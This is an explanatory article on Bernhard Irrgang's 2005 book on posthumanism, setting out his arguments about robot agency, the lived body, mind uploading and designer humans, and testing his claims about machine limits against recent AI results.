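# Bernhard Irrgang's "Posthumanes Menschsein?" (2005) on artificial intelligence, robots, cyborgs and designer humans

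## What is the book, and what debate did it enter?

*Posthumanes Menschsein?* (2005), by Bernhard Irrgang, is a German philosophical book on artificial intelligence, robots, cyborgs and genetically designed people. Irrgang (1953–2024) was professor of philosophy of technology at the Technical University of Dresden. The full title, with its long subtitle, translates as "Posthuman Human Existence? Artificial Intelligence, Cyberspace, Robots, Cyborgs and Designer Humans: Anthropology of the Artificial Human in the 21st Century". The academic publisher Franz Steiner issued the book as a 227-page paperback and still sells it. *Menschsein* is the ordinary German word for being human, so the main title, which is phrased as a question, is close to a contradiction.

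According to the publisher's summary, Irrgang traces the main positions in literature, artificial intelligence, robotics and human genetics. Literature is included because novelists took up the subject early. The summary opens by remarking that in science fiction, robots or the new "gene-rich" (people with superior genes) have already taken power. It ends with his thesis that technology should aim at intelligent cooperation with people, because replacing them is not a defensible goal.

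This is a claim about what engineers should aim for. Somebody could accept it and still expect machines to match people at everything one day, or be sure that machines will always fall short and still see no harm in trying. Irrgang also had views on what machines can do, which need separate arguments.

### What can be known of its contents

The full text of the book does not seem to be freely available online, and Franz Steiner's page for it has no table of contents. The subtitle runs from artificial intelligence through robots and cyborgs to designer humans, and the chapters may well follow the same order, though this is a guess.

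A reader without the paperback can check the bibliographic record, the list of fields, the thesis sentence and a few lines the publisher reprints from a 2007 review from the Society for Philosophy and Technology. The reviewer reports that Irrgang analyses the new technologies using Descartes's division of the human being into body and mind, the philosophy of the body, the theory of action, and the tradition of philosophical anthropology. The reviewer adds that Irrgang draws on both continental and analytic philosophy and makes connections to literature. Publishers pick such lines to sell books, so they are poor evidence of quality. The list of Irrgang's tools is probably accurate, though, because he used the same ones elsewhere.

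Irrgang also cites the book himself in *Intersubjectivity, “Other Intelligences” and the Philosophical Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction*, an English paper with references up to 2008. He cites it for two claims. The first is that a robot's behaviour may be comparable to a person's when seen from outside, because both go through similar steps. The second is a reply to positivists, whom he describes as denying that moral action and human freedom exist because an action viewed as a purely physical process is just another event. Irrgang answers that our awareness of ourselves contradicts this. He gives no page numbers for either claim, so the citations show that the book deals with these points, but not its exact wording or examples.

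The rest of that paper is less reliable as evidence of what the book says, because Irrgang makes many further claims in it about robots, animals and people without referring to the book, and he had had at least three years to change his mind or refine his terms. The paper's bibliography also lists two shorter pieces from 2005, a conference paper on ethical acts in robotics and a German essay asking whether the cyborg is Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, the "overman" who is to come after present humanity. Both are good evidence of what occupied Irrgang in the year of the book, but they can't substitute for any of its chapters.

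### The author and his method

Irrgang came from Würzburg. He studied philosophy, Catholic theology, German and Indology there, and philosophy and theology at Passau and Munich, according to the library record RelBib's *Irrgang, Bernhard 1953-2024*. From 1993 to 2019 he taught in Dresden, where he was one of the first professors at an institute of philosophy the university founded in 1992. His colleague Rohbeck (2024), in *Obituary for Prof. em. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang*, credits him with almost thirty monographs and writes that his work in the ethics of technology was guided by the Christian image of man. The publisher's summary of the 2005 book contains no theological premise, and the book's thesis does not depend on one.

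Irrgang's method combined two schools, phenomenology and hermeneutics. Phenomenology is the study of experience as it appears to the person having it, before any scientific explanation. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. It began with scripture, law and other texts, and philosophers later extended it to actions, institutions and tools. A phenomenologist would describe what hammering is like for someone who knows how to do it, who keeps the nail in view and stops noticing the hammer. A hermeneutic philosopher would ask what the hammer means to people in a workshop who already share a trade. Both start from the user, whereas an engineer would start from the hammer's weight and material.

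Irrgang worked on the subject until the end of his career. His chair's page at TU Dresden, *Willkommen an der Professur für Technikphilosophie*, lists a body-oriented anthropology, developed through debate about artificial intelligence, among its research for 2014 to 2019. *Bernhard Irrgang* (2024), an article in *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger*, covers two of his later books, one of them on robot consciousness, automated decisions and transhumanism.

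### The debate around 2005

"Posthuman" had several meanings by the time Irrgang put it in a title, and people often disagreed about what it referred to. In his history of the term, *Genealogie des Posthumanismus* (2024), the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter attributes the first critical use of "posthumanism" to the literary scholar Ihab Hassan, who in 1977 published a parody of a medieval disputation with speakers called Pretext, Text and Context. Hassan thought a posthuman philosophy would have to deal with artificial intelligence first. He had in mind HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, and asked whether such machines would replace the human brain, improve it or merely extend its power.

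The later parties can be sorted fairly well by their answers to that question. Those who answer "replace" hold what may be called technological posthumanism, the view that machines or technically created beings will, and perhaps should, succeed the human species. The roboticist Hans Moravec is the usual example. Those who answer "improve" or "extend" are closer to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their present bodily and mental limits. Examples include Max More and the Extropians, a movement of the 1990s. Transhumanists intend the person who takes the drug or receives the implant to enjoy the result, whereas technological posthumanists can be content with successors who are not a continuation of any existing person.

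The border between the two camps is not sharp. Suppose someone copies a human mind into a computer and the body dies. If the copy is the same person, this is the most extreme form of transhumanism; if not, a machine has replaced a human being. The two camps would be describing the same event in different words.

Writers used the terms just as loosely. Herbrechter mentions Oliver Krüger's 2004 study, which discusses Moravec, More, the physicist Frank Tipler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky together in a chapter on "posthumanist philosophy", but Herbrechter calls the same men gurus of transhumanist theory. In his talk *Posthumanism's German Genealogies*, he describes transhumanists as people who want to surpass the human either by enhancement or through an AI successor species, which puts both views under one name. The distinction matters for Irrgang because a thesis against replacing people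 directly contradicts technological posthumanism, while someone who only wants a better memory can accept that thesis.

A third group, working in cultural theory, used the same word for a different project. In 1985 the theorist Donna Haraway published a manifesto about the cyborg, a being made of both living and technical parts. She used the figure mainly for political ends, to challenge the firm lines that people draw between human, animal and machine. N. Katherine Hayles followed in 1999 with *How We Became Posthuman*, in which, as Herbrechter recounts, she criticised the transhumanist fantasy of life without a body. Posthumanists in this group want to leave behind humanism, meaning a particular picture of the human being as the centre and measure of everything. In *Für einen kritischen Posthumanismus*, Herbrechter (2024) writes that prophets of a posthuman future proclaim the end of the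 human being, while he wants only to examine the possible end of one way of seeing human beings.

Some of the debate concerned things that people were already doing. Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, had microchips implanted in his body in several experiments to find out how it felt to live as a cyborg. Genetics also made the debate urgent by raising the prospect of designer humans, people whose traits someone has chosen in advance using genetic technology. *Der verbesserungsbedürftige Mensch und die posthumanistischen Kulturen* (roughly, "The human in need of improvement and the posthumanist cultures") dates the modern argument over enhancement to the 1990s, when progress in the Human Genome Project made germline interventions, genetic changes that descendants inherit, seem possible. In a 2023 version of his talk, Herbrechter names Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas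 as the main voices in the debate over "our posthuman future". He places that debate in the 1990s, but Habermas's book on the future of human nature came out in 2001 and Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002, so the debate was still fresh when Irrgang was writing.

The subtitle of Irrgang's book brings robots, cyborgs and designer humans together under the phrase "the artificial human". Robots are artefacts that may come to resemble people, while designer humans are people who resemble artefacts at least in having a specification that someone else drew up. Cyborgs fall somewhere between the two.

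### America, Germany and the missing word

According to the publisher's summary, the discussion of posthuman existence was in full swing in the United States and rather subdued in Germany. Herbrechter (2016) gives some support for this in *Kritischer Posthumanismus*. He searched the database of the Modern Language Association, the main bibliography for English studies, for "posthuman" and related words. He found 5 entries up to 1990, 59 by 2000, 179 by 2005 and over 700 by 2016, so the total tripled in the five years before Irrgang's book. He also remarked that the new paradigm was perhaps less well established in German than in English. But a database for scholars of English is bound to cover little German philosophy, so the figures show rapid growth in the English-speaking world and are little evidence that the discussion was subdued elsewhere.

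Germans had been discussing much of this without using the word, as Habermas did in his writing on genetics. Herbrechter points to an older line of gloomy books, including Günther Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being") of 1956 and Ulrich Horstmann's *Das Untier* ("The Monster") of 1983, which looks back on humanity after its disappearance. He also quotes the media theorist Bernhard Siegert, who writes that in the United States the idea of the posthuman grew out of the blurring of the boundary between man and machine. French and German authors, he writes, came to it by attacking humanism as a system of meaning, and the Germans did so by studying media.

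Irrgang's book has an unusual place in Siegert's account of the debate. It takes up the American question, about people and machines, and the reviewer's list suggests that Irrgang answered it largely with older European philosophy. "Subdued" fairly describes the German response to Moravec or the Extropians, but not German interest in whether technology makes human beings superfluous. Herbrechter counts the book, together with Raimar Zons's *Die Zeit des Menschen* ("The Time of the Human Being") of 2001, among the more prominent early German commentaries critical of posthumanism.

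Irrgang's subtitle also reflects the book's date. Herbrechter (2025), in *Critical Posthumanism Now*, divides the discussion into phases. The first centred on the cyborg, the prosthesis and the enhancement of the body, and the next includes increasingly autonomous and generative AI. Although the subtitle lists artificial intelligence first, its terms "cyberspace", "cyborgs" and "designer humans" belong to the first phase.

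### The human being and the lived body

Irrgang called his book an "anthropology", which placed it in the German tradition of philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy that asks what a human being is. Its best-known twentieth-century authors include Max Scheler, Helmuth Plessner and Arnold Gehlen. Herbrechter explains that they started from the idea that human nature is open and underdetermined. Gehlen called the human being a *Mängelwesen*, or deficient being, an animal with weak instincts and hardly any fur or claws, which survives by making tools and institutions.

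Both sides of the posthumanism debate can use this starting point. If people have always made up for their deficiencies with technology, then an implant is only the latest tool, and it is hard to say when anyone would stop being human. Transhumanists can welcome that conclusion. But on the same premise, technology exists for the sake of a needy, bodily creature, and a machine that replaced that creature would have no deficiency of its own to make up for. Critics of replacement can build on this second reading. It fits Irrgang's preference for cooperation well, though the publisher's summary does not show whether he argued from Gehlen.

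The reviewer's phrase "philosophy of the body" points to a distinction that German makes with two nouns. *Körper* is the body as a physical object, which a doctor can examine. *Leib*, usually translated as "lived body", is the body as a person experiences it and acts through it. Someone running downstairs to answer the door moves their legs without treating them as objects to be operated. When a leg has gone to sleep, its owner has to lift it with both hands, and for a minute or two it is almost entirely *Körper*.

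Irrgang took the idea of the lived body, or *Leib*, from the phenomenologists Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In his later paper he uses Merleau-Ponty's example of a person feeling his own right hand. The hand is a visible thing among others in the world, but it also belongs to the person who feels it. A body is a *Leib*, he writes, because consciousness and physical body are present together in it. Anyone who proposes to move a mind from a brain to a computer assumes that the two can be separated without loss and that the body is mere equipment. Someone who thinks in terms of the lived body would dispute that assumption first, and the same objection applies to a robot that has only equipment.

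## What can AI and robots do, and what can they not do, according to Irrgang?

Irrgang thought that machines could do much of what people do, sometimes better, but that there would be nobody in the machine doing it. He explained his reasoning in two English papers. He presented *Ethical Acts in Robotics* at a computer ethics conference in 2005, the year the book came out, and republished it in the magazine *Ubiquity* in 2006. The other, on intersubjectivity and robots, appeared in the journal *Prajna Vihara* in 2008.

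The book evidently contained the beginning and the end of this reasoning. In the 2008 paper, Irrgang credits two claims to it: the outward likeness of robots and people, and the reply to the positivists. He cites the book for a few more points in his chapter in Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014). The papers are the only evidence for most of the steps in between.

### From the loom to the humanoid robot

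Irrgang's reasoning starts with weaving. A hand weaver lifts some of the threads, passes the shuttle through the gap, beats the new thread tight and begins again. An observer can write this sequence down, and an engineer can then build a machine that carries it out. Irrgang calls such a sequence an action scheme (*Handlungsschema*), a pattern of action whose goal and steps someone has fixed in advance. The engineer designs the loom to serve the weaver's purpose, so the loom needs no purpose of its own.

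According to Irrgang, the builders of spinning machines and looms were the first to copy complex technical action in this way, during the Industrial Revolution, and roboticists still do the same. He sees no fundamental difference between an automatic loom and a humanoid robot. Future robots may extend the method to perceiving and moving about, which are useful far outside the factory, and everyday life will become more mechanised, but Irrgang sees this as a continuation of the same development.

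In the 2014 chapter, Irrgang uses Aristotle to identify the work that machines can take over. Aristotle had imagined that if shuttles wove by themselves, masters would need no slaves. Irrgang uses Aristotle's word *poiesis* for routine making, which slaves did in antiquity and assembly-line workers did later, and he assigns all of it to machines. He classes planning a house and fitting the plan to the site as *praxis*, which he reserves for people. He also counts repair and maintenance as creative work.

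The chapter mentions robots in Japanese elder care, and a simple care task can illustrate its argument. A robot in a nursing home might bring a resident, Mrs Weber, her blood pressure tablet at eight every morning. A nurse doing this job finds the room, checks the name against a list, holds out the tablet with a glass of water and waits until Mrs Weber has swallowed it. An engineer can program each of these steps, and the nursing home sets the goal. The robot's actions would look much like the nurse's.

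A more famous example of outward likeness in Irrgang's book seems to be world champion Garry Kasparov's reaction to losing at chess to the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov found the machine's play intuitive and inventive, although it had calculated what a person would have done by feel. He concluded that enough quantity turns into quality, at least in chess. An observer can easily mistake calculation for intuition, so looking intuitive is not enough to make a machine a subject.

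### Action without an acting subject

The film leaves out the nurse's own perspective. She does not need to watch it to know that she is holding out a glass, because she is the one holding it. Irrgang calls this first-person side of an action, which exists only for the one performing it, the execution aspect (*Vollzugsaspekt*). It belongs to someone with a lived body. An engineer who simulates the nurse's action copies what an observer could record, and Irrgang concludes that the simulation cannot include her perspective. Without it, he writes, one cannot speak of human action, and the robot acts only "in the abstract sense of the word".

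Irrgang therefore describes what a robot does as action without an acting subject. He took the idea from *Soi-même comme un autre* ("Oneself as Another"), a 1990 book by the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Ricoeur criticised analytic philosophers for asking what someone had done and why, but losing sight of who had done it. Irrgang thinks this way of describing action, which Ricoeur found inadequate for people, is accurate for robots. One can say what the care robot did (it delivered a tablet) and why (the schedule required it), but there is no "who" that did it.

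In the 2014 chapter, Irrgang cites the book, together with the 2008 paper, for the view that it is uncertain whether robots can become conscious of their actions, or plan and decide like humans, even if engineers program some sort of learning into them. This is a fairly mild doubt. He is much firmer in *Ethical Acts in Robotics*, where he asks how anyone could attribute subjecthood to machines and answers, "Only by a miracle!"

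### Who answers for the wrong tablet?

If the robot gives Mrs Weber her neighbour's tablet, people can still judge what happened, Irrgang says, because an action scheme has a goal structure that they can assess whether or not there is a subject. Handing out medicine without checking the name is a bad scheme. Responsibility for the consequences lies with the programmer who created the scheme and put it into the machine, not with the robot.

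The earlier paper, *Ethical Acts in Robotics*, is less clear. One sentence, in rather broken English, appears to attribute the consequences to the robot as well. But Irrgang distinguishes between describing a cause and holding a person responsible, so he probably meant only that the robot caused the mix-up, as a faulty brake causes an accident. He also writes that moral responsibility requires a participant with personality or subjectivity. By contrast, the American philosopher John Sullins argued in 2006 that some robots are moral agents.

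According to Irrgang, people can take responsibility for technical systems only if they can control them. He therefore thinks nobody should build a technology that is completely out of control and could cause heavy damage.

Calling the robot autonomous, as its manufacturer might, changes none of this. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, point out that engineers use the word descriptively, while its use for human beings is normative. An engineer can call a robot autonomous because it finds its own way down a corridor, but that doesn't settle whether it could owe Mrs Weber an apology.

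### Frame and horizon

Irrgang's second argument concerns how flexible machines can be. He writes that a robot behaves within a frame, while humans act within a horizon. He uses "frame" to mean fixed limits, which the technician sets for a robot, and "horizon" to mean an open field of possibilities that shifts as the person moves.

One morning Mrs Weber waves the tablet away and says that she has already had hers. She may mean a tablet from the night nurse or the cup of tea on the table, or she may be confused. A nurse who knows that her husband died last week might put the tray down and talk to her for a while, even though that isn't part of the eight o'clock job. The robot can respond only in the ways its programmers provided for a refusal.

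Irrgang bases his point about language on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of AI. According to Dreyfus, people notice things at the edge of their attention, tolerate ambiguity and tell what matters from what doesn't. They understand words from their context, and the widest context is a shared culture. Researchers who tried to list the concepts of just one narrow domain for a computer found the work extremely laborious. Irrgang concludes that human behaviour cannot consist merely of processing a certain number of elements by rules.

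Tacit knowledge, which is skill or know-how that its possessor cannot fully put into rules, poses a similar difficulty. An experienced nurse can feel how much help someone needs to sit up, but would have trouble writing it down. Citing the sociologist Harry Collins, Irrgang grants that one can often find a rule afterwards for an action that seemed to follow none, but he says such a rule does not hold for the future. He takes the limits on formalising tacit knowledge as evidence that AI will never reach the level of natural intelligence, let alone human intelligence.

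Irrgang distinguishes three kinds of "other intelligence" that a person can meet. Other human beings have a model of themselves and are aware of their future and their death. Animals, which he calls "natural intelligence", have consciousness and perhaps self-consciousness. Machines that operate autonomously have neither consciousness nor a model of themselves.

This classification does not match the contrast between frame and horizon, because Irrgang also puts animals in a frame, one that comes from nature. On his view, a dog has experiences but no horizon. So even proof that robots are stuck in a frame would not show that they have no experiences, and Irrgang needs a separate argument for each claim.

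Irrgang credited machines with considerable ability within set limits. In *Ethical Acts in Robotics* he considers robots superior to people at some routine tasks under stable conditions, and speaks of the "increasing authority and competence of machines". He notes that societies leave more and more decisions to information systems because people cannot make responsible decisions extremely quickly. He expected engineers to build robots with something like feelings, but he also compared the machines of his day to newborn babies, which need constant care. The 2014 chapter begins with a service robot that can open an ordinary door but not one whose frame has warped.

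### The claims about performance in 2026

Some of these claims are about what machines can achieve, and people can check them. Irrgang says a robot cannot give itself instructions, because it is bound to the structure of instructions its makers gave it. This described looms and most industrial robots well, but it does not fit a learned system, whose makers train a network on examples and feedback instead of writing out the steps it will take.

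The clearest counterexample comes from mathematics. In November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published in Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, but nobody could have programmed the steps of the proof in advance, because nobody knew them. An action scheme fixes both the goal and the steps beforehand, whereas here only the goal was fixed.

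Irrgang could answer that training is also a frame, only a very large one. In a sense it is, but a frame that leaves room for a proof mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is not much of a limit. If a frame allows any behaviour at all, calling training a frame doesn't help us predict what a system will do.

Mathematics suits machines well because a computer can check each step. Ordinary research work is messier. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported on tasks that its researchers had given to AI agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

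This spread seems to fit Irrgang's view in part, since monitoring sounds closer to the stable routine in which he thought machines excel. The agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in that range. But his claim was about what machines cannot do in principle, and a success rate that doubles in seven months does not seem to be approaching a fixed limit.

Irrgang's claim about tacit skill has held up worst. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues described a surgical robot that had learned by imitating human demonstrations, in *SRT-H*, a paper in the journal *Science Robotics*. They tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, where it had to clip and cut the duct and the artery in a sequence of 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. Eight is a small sample, and a living patient, unlike these organs, bleeds and breathes. Still, the robot showed the kind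 of manual skill that surgeons acquire by practice and cannot fully explain.

Irrgang may well be right that a surgeon's touch can't be turned into a list of rules, and nobody has done it yet. But he wrongly assumed that a machine can have a skill only if the skill is first turned into such a list. Kim's robot learned from examples, much as an apprentice does, and its designers can't write the skill down either.

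In the 2014 chapter, Irrgang grants that robots might learn patterns of behaviour, but says that this would not be human learning because the resulting knowledge would lack the first-person and second-person perspectives. His objection no longer concerns performance, since the robot may learn to do everything the nurse does and still lack the execution aspect.

The rule that the programmer is responsible also works poorly for learned systems. If the care robot learned its job from thousands of recordings, no programmer created the scheme that led to the wrong tablet. Somebody collected the recordings, somebody else trained the network, and the nursing home decided to use it. Gunkel (2017) asks who or what should answer for the consequences of decisions by robotic systems.

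But this problem affects only the programmer and does not by itself make the robot responsible. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and Gimpel want to reserve the word "agent" for human beings even where machine learning has made the system a black box. Irrgang could have said something similar, since *Ethical Acts in Robotics* also refers to humans' collective responsibility. His condition about control then largely decides whether a robot should be given a task. A nursing home that cannot predict or correct what its robot will do with medicines should not let it hand them out.

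### Could any performance count against the second claim?

None of this refutes the claim about first-person execution. Someone who shares Irrgang's view can accept every figure above and reply that proofs and operations are the external side of action, which an observer can record. That reply works against any future achievement by a machine too. But if a robot's achievements can't show whether it is a subject, neither can its failures, so the robot that failed at a warped door frame isn't evidence for Irrgang's view.

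Functionalists would say that performance can count. They define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away, complain and be careful next time. Awareness of one's own action would also have a role, such as keeping track of what one is doing and noticing when it goes wrong. If some state in the care robot filled that whole role, the robot would be aware of handing over the tablet, whatever it was made of.

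On this view, good performance is evidence of the right inner organisation, though not proof of it. A machine might behave perfectly by using an enormous table of ready-made answers, without having this organisation, so a functionalist would also want to look inside the machine. Some of what Irrgang denies to machines can be checked this way. For example, he says that they have no model of themselves, and engineers could find out whether a robot keeps a representation of its own arm and uses it to tell that the glass is slipping.

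Irrgang's argument against machine awareness has a gap. He reasons that engineers copy behaviour as it appears from outside, so the copy has no inner experience. But describing something from outside doesn't show that it has no experience of its own. A neuroscientist also describes the nurse's brain entirely from outside, and the nurse still has a first-person perspective.

Irrgang also makes his position harder to defend by saying, in the 2008 paper, that we never describe the mental states of other humans, animals or machines but only attribute them. If that is right, his denial that a robot is a subject is also an attribution, and he has to defend his reasons for it. He thinks there are good reasons for attributing human intelligence to humans alone.

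Irrgang's best reason is the second-person perspective. Children discover other people as persons at about nine to twelve months, long before they could infer anything from behaviour, and Irrgang uses this against the sceptic who wonders whether other people have minds. The argument answers that sceptic well, but it is less useful when people start to treat a machine as a person, as some owners of companion robots might. Irrgang calls such attachment the "pet syndrome" and does not think it reveals anything about the robot.

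To explain why the child is right about its mother and the owner wrong about the robot, Irrgang has to return to the lived body, which the mother has and the robot lacks. A functionalist will ask what living tissue contributes that nothing else could, and neither paper contains an answer. His arguments therefore don't fully support his flat denial that a machine could be a subject. The milder doubt for which he cites the book is much easier to defend.

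## Why does Irrgang reject replacing or surpassing human beings?

Irrgang's thesis makes most sense as a reply to people who thought replacing human beings would be good. The best known of them was the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Seyringer's *Post-zerebrale Utopien* (2014), Moravec expected intelligent artificial creatures to populate a postbiological age. They would be alive in the sense that they could reproduce themselves, but they would not grow frail or die early. He called them our mind children because scientists would conceive them in their brains and bring them up in laboratories. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared humanity to an aged parent who fades away while the children seek their own fortunes, and he thought little need be lost. Most parents hope their children will outdo them, and Moravec saw no reason to feel differently about artificial children.

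Moravec also proposed a procedure for people who did not want to fade away. A surgeon cuts the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the patient's brain and connects the cut ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes the signals across and records them. It uses the recordings to build a model of the patient's mental activity, and later adds messages of its own that give the patient new knowledge and skills. As the brain fails in old age, the computer takes over one function after another until the brain dies and, according to Moravec, the mind is entirely in the computer. Because the change is gradual, there is no obvious moment at which the patient stops existing. One of the first improvements he suggested was delaying boredom, so that people could work calmly on even the most tedious problem.

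Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected people to merge gradually with their machines, through tiny devices in the brain, until the artificial part did most of the thinking. People would become their own successors instead of being replaced. Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, recalls that nobody he spoke to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of Kurzweil. Kurzweil became central to the debate with *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in 2005, the same year as Irrgang's book. If Irrgang discussed Kurzweil, he probably relied on earlier works such as *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

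The transhumanist argument can start from ordinary examples. Nobody thinks that vaccinations, glasses and twelve years of school make a girl less human, although lessons change her brain. A transhumanist will ask why a drug that improves her memory should be different. The reply that medicine only repairs what is broken is hard to defend, because a vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity she did not have. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2021), a German political foundation, explains that transhumanists still see themselves as humanists because they share humanism's respect for reason, science and progress.

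In *Der Transhumanismus auf dem Prüfstand*, Göcke and Meier-Hamidi describe how the same reasoning begins with genetic, neurotechnological and prosthetic changes and may end with a human-machine being or an entity in cyberspace. According to Dürr, in *Homo Novus*, transhumanists want to steer evolution towards a better future for humanity, "or rather, their artificial successors". At that point, the argument is no longer about the girl with the better memory.

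### The person as a pattern

In Moravec's view, which he called "pattern identity", a person is the pattern of processes going on in a head and body, and survives as long as that pattern continues. This has some plausibility, since a woman of sixty has exchanged most of her atoms since she was twenty but is still the same woman. Kurzweil compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

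Uploading requires this premise in full, because the patient wants to survive. The idea of mind children requires only a weaker version: that intelligence can run on another carrier, whether or not any particular person is preserved.

The idea also had support from science. Seyringer explains that many cognitive scientists treated all thinking as information processing and hoped to model it completely by simulation. The biologist Richard Dawkins had added the theory of memes, which are tunes, ideas and fashions that spread from brain to brain by imitation. Some enthusiasts thought a personality consisted largely of memes, so a machine could take over most of it.

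The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed Moravec and Kurzweil for the *New York Times*, was impressed by the technology but thought the philosophy was poor. He thought they made mistakes about consciousness and relied too heavily on the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's.

### Irrgang's reply

Irrgang denies that the same intelligence could move from one carrier to another. He writes in his 2008 paper that intelligence embedded in machines, in organisms and in human bodies "is always something different". When a pianist knows a sonata by heart, for example, much of what she knows concerns the span of her own hands and the weight of her arms. A program on Moravec's computer would have no hands, even if the computer had recorded every signal about hers.

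Moravec had anticipated this, imagining a mind that could connect at will to "rented" artificial bodies or to simulated ones. For Irrgang, though, a body that someone could rent would be equipment, not a lived body. If he is right, the pianist is dead, even though the program contains a great deal of information about her.

Irrgang does accept that one kind of human thinking can be separated from the body and from its setting in everyday life, emotion and conversation. He finds an example in technology. People who built temples, weirs and irrigation systems needed a constructive way of thinking, which they could increasingly express in mathematics. Engineers later built this kind of thinking into machines. From Irrgang's point of view, then, Moravec mistakes one specialised human ability for the whole human mind.

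This is also a criticism of Descartes's dualism of mind and body, which the review quoted by the publisher names as a theme of the book. In the 2008 paper, Irrgang blames the Cartesian philosophy of consciousness for the problem of other minds. If my mind is hidden inside my body, I can never be sure that there is one inside yours. People who hope to upload their minds accept the same division, because a mind that merely lives in a body could leave it.

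But Moravec did not believe in a soul or a second substance. Krüger traces technological posthumanism back through cybernetics to *L'Homme machine*, an eighteenth-century book by a materialist that described the human being as a machine. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can compare the person to a knot, which is nothing over and above the rope and can be tied again in another rope. Irrgang therefore can't refute this view by refuting Descartes. He has to show that a person is not like a knot, and on this point he states his view of the lived body more than he argues for it.

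Irrgang could get some support from a different objection, that a program can be copied. If a computer can run one copy of the pianist, it can run two, and they cannot both be the one woman who went into hospital. Moravec's gradual method makes the transfer feel smoother, but the finished program would be just as easy to copy. This is a good reason to doubt that having the right pattern is enough to be a particular person, and one can accept it without any theory of the lived body.

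The idea of robots as "mind children" is harder to dismiss, because children continue something of their parents without being copies of them. Irrgang writes that people have implanted part of their practical know-how in machines, so a robot successor would inherit at least that. He would answer that robots "don't have 'world'", meaning that they have no life of their own in which their actions have a place. That answer depends on there being nobody in the machine, which he did not prove.

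The two sides also compare humans and machines by opposite standards. Seyringer says that in the visions of the 1990s the human being looked like a *Mängelwesen*, badly equipped for a world of high-performance machines. Windisch (2019), in *Roboter als moral agents und das Kriterium der moralischen Verantwortung*, uses the same word for Irrgang's robots, because Irrgang measures them against people and lists what they lack. Neither comparison is neutral, and a robot that falls short of a human may still work well as a robot.

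### Cyberspace, cyborgs and designer humans

All three are in the subtitle of the book, but the reasons that follow come mostly from the 2008 paper.

Irrgang describes software agents in cyberspace as digital valets or butlers and finds the metaphor useful. He objects when AI researchers reverse it and explain the human mind as a crowd of such agents. In his words, they replace the acting "I" with "a conglomeration of pseudo-'I's'". A butler books a train ticket for somebody who wants to travel, but a mind made up only of butlers would contain nobody who wants to. A functionalist would reply that wanting to travel could itself arise from many simple parts working together, none of which wants anything. For Irrgang, a person who moved into cyberspace permanently would give up the body that makes them someone.

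Irrgang has less reason to object to cyborgs. He calls the human lived body a special case in which nature, artefact and humanity come together, and he thinks that human skill has always shaped the everyday world technically. Merleau-Ponty, on whom he draws, gave the example of a blind man who, with practice, no longer feels the cane in his hand but feels the kerb at its tip. The cane has become part of his lived body, and a good artificial hand could do the same. Given these views, it would be odd for Irrgang to oppose prostheses or pacemakers, and nothing in the paper suggests that he did.

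Irrgang questioned the idea of the cyborg as a higher being in a 2005 essay, "Der Cyborg als der Übermensch Friedrich Nietzsches?" ("The Cyborg as Friedrich Nietzsche's Overman?"), published in a volume for the philosopher Hanna-Barbara Gerl-Falkovitz. The prophet in Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* gives little support to uploading the mind. He announces that the human being is something to overcome, which sounds like an argument for implants, but he also tells his listeners to stay faithful to the earth, mocks those who despise the body, and says that he is body through and through.

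Herbrechter also doubts that the technology would have impressed Nietzsche. He writes that transferring the human intellect to a machine does not yet bring about the overman, who would not be too proud to learn from a gnat. This alludes to an early essay in which Nietzsche remarks that a gnat, too, feels itself to be the centre of the world. On this reading, Moravec's mind children would continue the self-importance that the overman should leave behind. Irrgang probably answered the question in his title with no, but the title alone is not enough to be sure.

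The cane example also raises a difficulty for Irrgang, because if one artificial part can join the lived body, so can a second and a third. Moravec proposed in 1992 that people might replace their grey matter with electronics bit by bit as it failed. Suppose a patient absorbs each new part into her lived body, as the blind man absorbs his cane. After enough operations nothing organic is left, and Irrgang would have to say which operation killed her. He might say that the lived body fades gradually, as a person with dementia may, but then being a lived body is a matter of degree, and the line between a cyborg and an upload is less firm than he needs.

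Irrgang's main argument does not apply to designer humans, since a child whose parents chose her genes has a lived body like anyone else's. But he can reject the idea that a designer could specify a person. For example, parents who choose genes in the hope of a violinist may have a daughter who hates the violin. Irrgang writes that genes determine human development far less than that of other organisms, and that our brains and abilities depend more on our surroundings. He counts this among the first signs of human freedom.

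This is a reason to expect disappointment, but not a reason to forbid the attempt. A couple who wanted only to remove a gene for a fatal disease could agree with all of it. Habermas objected more directly. He feared that people whose traits someone else had chosen could not see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, and he too used the distinction between *Leib* and *Körper*. The "gene-rich" in the publisher's summary also raise a worry about power, because a genetically improved upper class might rule everyone else without replacing them. The term probably goes back to the biologist Lee Silver, who imagined such a class in 1997.

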